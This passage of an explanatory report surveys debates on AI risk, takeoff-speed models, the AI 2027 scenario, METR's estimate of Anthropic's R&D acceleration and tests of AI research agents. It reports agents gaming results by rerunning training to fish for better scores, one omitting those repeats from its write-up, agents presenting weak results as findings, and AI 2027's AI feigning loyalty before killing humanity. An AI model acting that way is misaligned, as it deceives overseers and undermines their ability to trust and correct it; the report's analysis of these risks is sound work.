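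Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, join the forums, take a job at an AI company because of what forum members say about doing good, and then read new safety papers on the same forums. Members who move into industry, universities and policy organisations take the ideas with them. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she kept meeting people who liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. She said some computer science professors had used its money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching, without asking what the donor wanted to promote. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, said in the same interview that groups linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on fellowships in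 Congress.

If a few funders hold the community together, it should shrink when one of them disappears. One did in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its Future Fund, a large new donor, dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community no longer existed a year later, but by 2024 it was bigger than ever, so it did not depend on that donor. This is only weak evidence against the claim that a few funders hold it together, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants and the release of ChatGPT had just made AI famous.

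Ahmed and colleagues did not study any other research community in depth, so they could not say whether this one is unusually closed. The critics' own field, AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as discrimination, looks similarly closed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that more than 80% of collaborations in AI safety and AI ethics stay within one field or the other. A closed group is more likely to miss a mistake, but critics still have to identify the mistake. Garfinkel did this when he criticised the argument that relies on a sudden jump in AI ability, which several people in the community had already moved away from.

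### The ideologies behind AGI

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement and had worked on AI safety, made a more hostile argument. They asked why so many companies want to build AGI at all. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the reason is a set of values with roots in the eugenics movement, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

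TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced the people, institutions and ideas that connect them. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres argued that some eugenicist prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its talk of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid answering for the harm they do.

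Torres told Hendrix that profit explains at most half of what AI companies do. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres thought hardly anyone would be talking about AGI without these ideologies.

The history partly supports this. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute and became DeepMind's first investor. The institute was founded in 2000 to speed up AGI and turned to the dangers only in 2005. So people who later warned about a race to build AGI helped start it. But Turing and Good had predicted machines that surpass humans long before most of the seven ideologies existed, and the idea might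 have attracted investors anyway once computers were fast enough.

The origins of ideas are also poor evidence about present attitudes. To show that prejudice is common among people who build AGI today, a critic would need to examine what they believe and do, and compare them with other engineers. Even if prejudice turned out to be common, that would not change the probability of Carlsmith's premises, because whether an AI system will seek power does not depend on who first worried about it.

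Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on their account of eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the problem is that AGI has "undefined" applications. Engineers can test a program that detects tumours because they know what it is for and can count its errors, but nobody can write such a test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks. Many in the AI-risk community share the worry that tests will miss dangerous behaviour, though they usually respond by trying to improve the tests.

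### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A common complaint is that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that extreme positions, both hopeful and fearful, weaken efforts to govern the technology. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI in poorer countries, makes the sharper claim that rich countries reduce imagined future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

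If the complaint is right about the public, people who read about extinction should become less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third, and no one took part in more than one. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

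Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after headlines about extinction | Clear after correction for many tests? |
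|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | no |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | no |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | no |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | no |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | borderline |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | no |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some will appear to show an effect by chance. Distraction would produce negative effects, but they found only one, and it disappeared when they repeated the test with more people. Whatever participants had read, they thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing present harms.

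The experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading a few headlines, so they cannot rule out a slow effect from years of news coverage. The participants came from a paid online panel in two rich countries. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Messages about existential risk are therefore unlikely to displace people's other worries.

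The complaint is harder to dismiss when it concerns institutions, because they have limited money and staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticises the safety frameworks published by leading AI companies, which specify the dangerous abilities that would oblige a company to act. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm, so discrimination against Black people does not oblige a company to act, however severe it becomes. The frameworks also influence which tests companies build, and those tests influence which research gets funded and published.

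Research priorities do differ. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers with those of 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and harm that people already experience, and the safety papers with risks from future abilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. But a division of labour would produce the same pattern as the displacement of work on present harms. Neither study tries to distinguish the two, which would require finding out whether a grant, a law or an inspector's time would have gone to present harms if nobody had talked about extinction.

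### Who paid for the industrial revolution?

Other critics object to comparing AI to the industrial revolution, because the comparison can make the people building AI look like great inventors and the harm they do look like a necessary part of progress. Companies have a commercial reason to encourage this view. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls current chatbots "brilliant marketing" for the idea that much bigger advances are close.

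The comparison looks less flattering in Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who has gained from new technology. They argue that higher productivity does not raise wages by itself. In the early decades of British industrialisation, many workers put in longer hours under stricter discipline and lived in filthy, crowded towns, while factory owners grew rich. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%, but most people who were adults in 1780 had died by 1840.

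Some of the harm occurred far from the factories. British mills needed cotton, and planters in the American South used slave labour to grow it. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

Average world income can rise while some people become much poorer. If 90 people become 20% richer and 10 lose half their income, average income still rises by 13%, assuming everyone started with the same amount. Muehlhauser's charts of life expectancy and output per person support the claim that the industrial revolution was a very large change and eventually improved most lives. They cannot show who suffered during the first sixty years, or whether anyone could have prevented that suffering.

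Acemoglu and Johnson think people could have. They attribute the later gains partly to trade unions and wider voting rights, which forced employers to share profits, and to technologies that gave workers new tasks. Cremer and Kemp add an example in which the technology itself was a choice. Early steam engines were less reliable and efficient than water mills, but owners could put them in towns, where many desperate people needed work.

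Bouscasse and colleagues, by contrast, blamed a rapidly growing population for the stagnant wages. This would weaken the case that workers were poor mainly because they lacked power. But it would offer little comfort about AI, because a company that can copy AI workers by the million in effect has a workforce that grows faster than any human population ever did. On either explanation, a change that makes the world much richer could leave a generation of workers no better off. That would be a great harm, though not an existential catastrophe, and it could happen without superintelligence.

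### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 these arguments moved from journals to television. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

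*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed with much of Coxon's warning and published an essay on 12 September calling for slower improvement in AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, thought 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one.

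In October, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the story of extinction. He said technology companies had spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that danger makes the inventions look more impressive. In his view, this led interviewers to assume that the people who build AI must know best. Ball thought the right reply was to challenge this framing rather than argue about the probabilities.

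He has a point about expertise. Knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an expert on how governments, armies and markets would respond to it, and most of Carlsmith's premises depend partly on such responses. But the industry did not invent the story. Bostrom described a superintelligence that destroys humanity in 2002, eight years before DeepMind was founded, and Good raised the possibility of extermination in 1959. Self-interest also explains some of the warnings better than others. Amodei and Altman may benefit if people think their products are extremely powerful, or if a general slowdown holds back their rivals, but Coxon gave up his job.

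Samrat X and Sharma point out that the bosses of AI companies may be trying to fool people and that AI may also kill people. Motives matter most when a claim rests on trust. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that outsiders cannot reproduce, so they have reason to discount it if they think his employer or his friends have influenced him. Carlsmith's argument depends less on trust, because readers can replace any of his figures with their own. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the leading arguments for AI risk on their merits, and suggests that doubts about them could make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, also dispute the claims without relying on a theory about why people believe them.

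The philosopher Huw Price had already objected to attacks on motives after the journal *Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation as a rough standard, at about one serious accident per ten million flights. If Hubinger's 10% was exaggerated a thousandfold, the chance would be one in 10,000, still a thousand times higher than the aviation rate. The comparison is crude because one figure is for a single flight and the other for a decade, and dividing the 10% by a thousand means little if it was only a guess. But suspicion about motives can rarely justify ignoring the risk altogether.

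The historian Rutger Bregman defended the warnings by appealing to the forecasters' record. A record is better evidence than a speaker's job title or presumed motives, because anyone can compare old predictions with what happened. But the record is mixed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 1978, and many people who doubted in 2016 that AI would soon write software or prove theorems were wrong too. A forecaster who got the past decade right has shown good judgement about how quickly AI improves, the subject of Carlsmith's first premise, but nobody yet has a record of predicting whether people would permanently lose control of such systems.

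## From 2023: whether AI speeds up its own development

Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines, but he had no way to calculate how long it would take. Since 2023, researchers have tried to calculate its length and, more recently, have looked for signs of an explosion inside AI companies. Such an explosion could happen in a few laboratories while the rest of the economy went on as before, so faster AI research does not by itself mean faster social change.

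### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson followed his report on explosive growth with *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long AI would take to go from readily being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do 100%, measuring the work by its economic value in 2020. Both percentages refer to what AI could do if firms made the effort to use it, so slow adoption would not count as a slow takeoff.

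Davidson measured progress by effective compute, the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in software. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it. Companies can close this gap by spending more on training, buying better chips and writing better software. As they close it, AI takes over more of the research on chips and software, and the gap closes faster.

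Davidson put the chance of a takeoff in under three years at about 50%, and in under one year at about 25%. His estimates did not require a single dramatic breakthrough, which answers part of Garfinkel's criticism of the older arguments. But they depend heavily on the 10,000-fold gap, for which he had only indirect evidence. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, companies would need four years to close a 10,000-fold gap but only two to close a 100-fold gap.

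### Can software improve itself?

In 2025, Forethought published two papers on whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving only the software that runs on existing chips, without new chip factories, which take years to build. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson explained that the answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI workers of a given ability, and cumulative effort means all the research that anyone has done so far.

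Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Each time software doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes more research than the last, because the easier ideas are gone. If *r* is 1.2, it takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research. Twice as many researchers finish this in 0.89 times as long (1.78 ÷ 2), so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. In general,

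time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^((1−r)/r)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | almost 5 years | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
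| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 1.1 years |

When *r* is above one, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. That is impossible because even perfect software needs some computation. As researchers approached that limit, *r* would presumably fall and the explosion would end. The practical question is how much AI would improve before then.

Nobody knows whether *r* is above one. The corresponding ratio for the American economy as a whole is about 0.32, so *r* would exceed one only if software were much easier to improve than technology in general, which it may be. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These put a lot of probability on values above one, but each range is wide and includes values below one. The data are also poor, because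 researchers have only very imperfect measures of both the effort put into AI software and the resulting progress.

The formula also leaves out experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power that doesn't grow when the number of researchers does. If researchers and experiments matter equally, doubling only the researchers raises research output by a factor of 1.41, the square root of two. With *r* at 1.2, the next software doubling still requires 1.78 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.26 times as long. Progress then slows, and *r* would have to be above 2 for it to speed up.

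Better software could relax this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a method that halves the compute needed to train a model also halves the compute needed to test the next idea, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the original formula holds again. This depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one, they have to test it at close to full size, and experiments need more compute as the models grow.

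Forethought's other paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2. It gave an explosion about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. One reader objected that half the inputs to an important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The model still helps show which unknowns matter most, but its probabilities mainly reflect the guesses put into it.

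### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a dated scenario based on this kind of reasoning. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. By early 2026, its AI systems help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. China steals the company's best model in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain builds a system that writes code better than any human, and by September it has one that is better than people at AI research in general. It runs 300,000 copies of this system at about 50 times human speed. Algorithms then improve about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. Waiting for experiments keeps the speed-up from being larger.

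The company also finds signs that the new system is working against it. Its staff must choose between stopping, which could let China catch up, and continuing to use a system they don't trust. The scenario has an ending for each choice. If OpenBrain continues, its AI systems pretend to be loyal until they control enough robots and factories, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. If it slows down, its researchers build a system they can understand, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

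The authors presented the scenario as one plausible future, and not all of them expected events to move so quickly. Its most useful feature is that the early parts are easy to check. A reader in late 2026 can compare the story with how much AI has sped up research at the leading companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed answer so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, putting in as many hours as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

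METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. The article left out the important restriction to well-specified tasks.

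The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that recent unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that public models alone could still suggest a single jump with no change in the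 underlying rate.

That jump came with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more computing power than the usual trend would predict. If so, progress might slow again once computing power returned to the trend. METR had access to Anthropic's data on computing power, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It described this judgement as substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

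Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

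Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "About two" would have described the estimate better than "less than two", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

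In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What a doubled pace would imply

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it was the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers much more than twofold.

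Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through both better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power still grows at its old rate. To double the total, software has to supply 1.5 units of progress instead of 0.5, so it must improve three times as fast. But software research needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not sped up, researchers have to work 3², or nine, times as fast. Cotra's range for this step was four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the researchers would need a still larger boost, and she settled on about ten.

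The answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate. By the same reasoning, and before allowing for the easier ideas running out, a pace 1.3 times the old one requires researchers to be only 2.6 times as fast, while a pace 3 times the old one requires them to be 25 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by either pace.

Direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers are inconclusive. Cotra cited informal reports from Anthropic staff of a boost of about 12 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as before, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued that under standard economic models, eight times as much code of the same quality would make researchers more than twice as productive, though colleagues at METR disagreed. METR (2026) surveyed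 people in the spring about their use of AI tools. Respondents typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR had some reasons to think even this was too high. They were estimating the value of their work, which usually rises less than its speed.

Cotra's most dramatic conclusion is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up research more than the growing difficulty of research and the shortage of experiments slow it down. In the earlier formula, *r* has to be high enough even after allowing for experiments. One year of faster progress does not show that it is, because a one-off gain from AI assistants could double the pace of research without starting an explosion. Mowshowitz reported that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the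 analysis behind this conclusion too.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads and which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, roughly what METR's doubling and its 80% share imply (2^0.8 is about 1.74). This put the real world about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of any member, but even the model he used in August gave less than a 4% chance of such a figure by November.

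They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they meant an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | judgement improves along with general ability |
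| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 | staff reports are accurate and the boost grows exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 | the remaining tasks are no harder to automate |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | some time in 2027 | a software-only explosion happens |
| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | the older model is sound |

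These methods share much of their evidence, which makes their agreement less convincing. Most depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about the company. The last method also relies on a model that had just made a poor prediction, giving a 4% probability to what happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but could not reach a strong conclusion. If the model's starting values were wrong, keeping only the runs that match what happened can correct them, but this would not fix a model that misrepresents how AI research works.

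### What agents still cannot do

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI cannot yet do AI research alone. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The testers picked a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks for themselves, to invent something as good, starting from an older method. The agents had never seen the paper on the newer method, and each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

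OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement by a generous measure, and 15% after the testers accounted for how slowly its method ran. This improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not find a method that helped. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol omitted the repeats from its write-up.

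Newer models probably had the human paper in their training data, so they no longer had to come up with the idea. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 began to copy the method but gave up after a few disappointing experiments. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. However, Epoch AI tested only one discovery, and noted that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

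Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the questions behind two unpublished research papers to agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then marked the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference. Ordinary anonymous review would have been less reliable. When NeurIPS, one such conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

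The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of two and one out of six. The agents started with sensible ideas, but tested them on data sets that were too small and presented the weak results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never made another fundamental change of direction. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

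Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But similar weaknesses appeared in other tests. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own topics and produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated these as good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but low in novelty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

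METR found both rapid progress and the same weakness in a single study. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Companies train AI largely by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer but much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

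### Faster research with failing agents

These failures do not rule out a large speed-up, because a company does not have to leave an agent alone for six days. Suppose a researcher used to spend 80 days of a project writing code and running experiments, and another 20 choosing the question and judging the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times as fast but does not speed up the rest, the project takes 28 days instead of 100. The researcher then finishes about 3.6 times as many projects a year, even if the AI would fail every one of them alone.

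Supervision can also take little time compared with the work it saves. An experienced researcher might have needed only a few minutes on the first day to tell Kirgis and colleagues' agents that their data sets were too small. Some AI research also consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as making a training run faster, and agents have already beaten human experts at several of these.

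But if AI cannot help with the last 20 days, the researcher can become at most five times as productive, however fast the rest gets. For a tenfold gain like the one Cotra inferred, the work AI cannot speed up must have taken less than a tenth of a researcher's time. This is possible if AI also helps people think through what to try next, or if Anthropic's internal models have much better judgement than the models in these tests. Otherwise, some of the acceleration probably has another cause, or the true figure is closer to the bottom of METR's range.

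The formula for a software explosion is stricter still, since it assumes AI does all the research. While people still choose the questions, adding AI workers doesn't add people to direct them. The forecasts therefore depend on how quickly AI acquires good research judgement. METR's doubled pace is weak evidence on this, because it refers to well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest. The AI Futures Project's straight-line forecast assumes that judgement will keep improving too. It may, since models improved quickly at coding and mathematics after years of poor results, but companies have not yet found an equally good way to train judgement.

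### Forecasts in late 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November, and mathematics was a major reason. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The comparison with mathematics is limited because a computer can check a proof line by line but cannot check the choice of a research programme that way, though it still encourages those who expect fast progress.

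Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate in which Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He is an unusual sceptic because he and Besiroglu had argued that AI able to replace workers could well cause explosive economic growth. In earlier essays, he had also argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back an explosion based on software alone.

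Forecasts like these are hard to compare because they refer to different events. A superhuman AI researcher might exist inside one company while almost everyone else kept working as before. Lifland and colleagues gave separate probabilities, between 35% and 65%, that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028. Those forecasts are about what AI could do, and firms might take much longer to use it. Full automation would also include physical work, which needs robots as well as software.

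The earlier events may matter more for the risk of catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or slowdown because they thought companies did not know how to make a superhuman AI researcher share their aims. If such a system designed its successors within weeks, its makers would have little time to find a fault before the next generation inherited it. Lifland and colleagues also thought China could probably steal the methods for building the system. Either danger could arise before the economy had noticeably changed. Even Erdil's 20% before 2029 is twice the chance Karnofsky gave in 2016 to transformative AI arriving within 20 years, and Karnofsky had thought that chance high enough to make the subject a priority.

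## From 2025: whether society can change as fast as AI

Faster AI research affects most people only after somebody turns it into products, other people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect these later steps to take decades, however fast the research goes. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out. Many readers have since treated the two works as rivals. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to deal with most of the dangers of AI as they appear.

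### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. In adoption, a person, team or firm decides to use a product. The last stage, diffusion, includes the changes in organisations, laws and social norms needed to get the full benefit. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down.

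| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | an AI code editor | experiments on how much it helps users | products are less reliable than tests of ability suggest |
| Adoption | people making simple apps with AI | surveys | people need time to learn, and safety comes first |
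| Diffusion | extreme personalisation | economic statistics | organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers find out what to fix by watching people use a product. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, illustrates this with chess and driving. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, and its losses hurt no one. A driverless car that learns from its mistakes on a public road may kill someone, so engineers have to test each version cautiously before they let the next one do more. The work that led to the driverless cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, began about twenty years ago.

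A hypothetical example shows why faster research might make little difference. Suppose a new way of reading medical scans takes one year to invent, two to turn into a product, four to test and approve, and ten more for hospitals to retrain their staff and reorganise around it. AI that did the invention and the engineering instantly would cut the total only from 17 years to 14. To save much more, it would also have to shorten the approval or the reorganisation, and most of the dispute is about whether it could.

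### Hospitals and factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety comes partly from their earlier study of about fifty kinds of software that predict what individuals will do. Courts, insurers and child-protection agencies use such predictions to make decisions with serious consequences. Most of the software used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none of it used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Complex models are risky in such work because nobody can foresee every situation in which they will be used. A sepsis-detection tool from Epic, a medical-records software company, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

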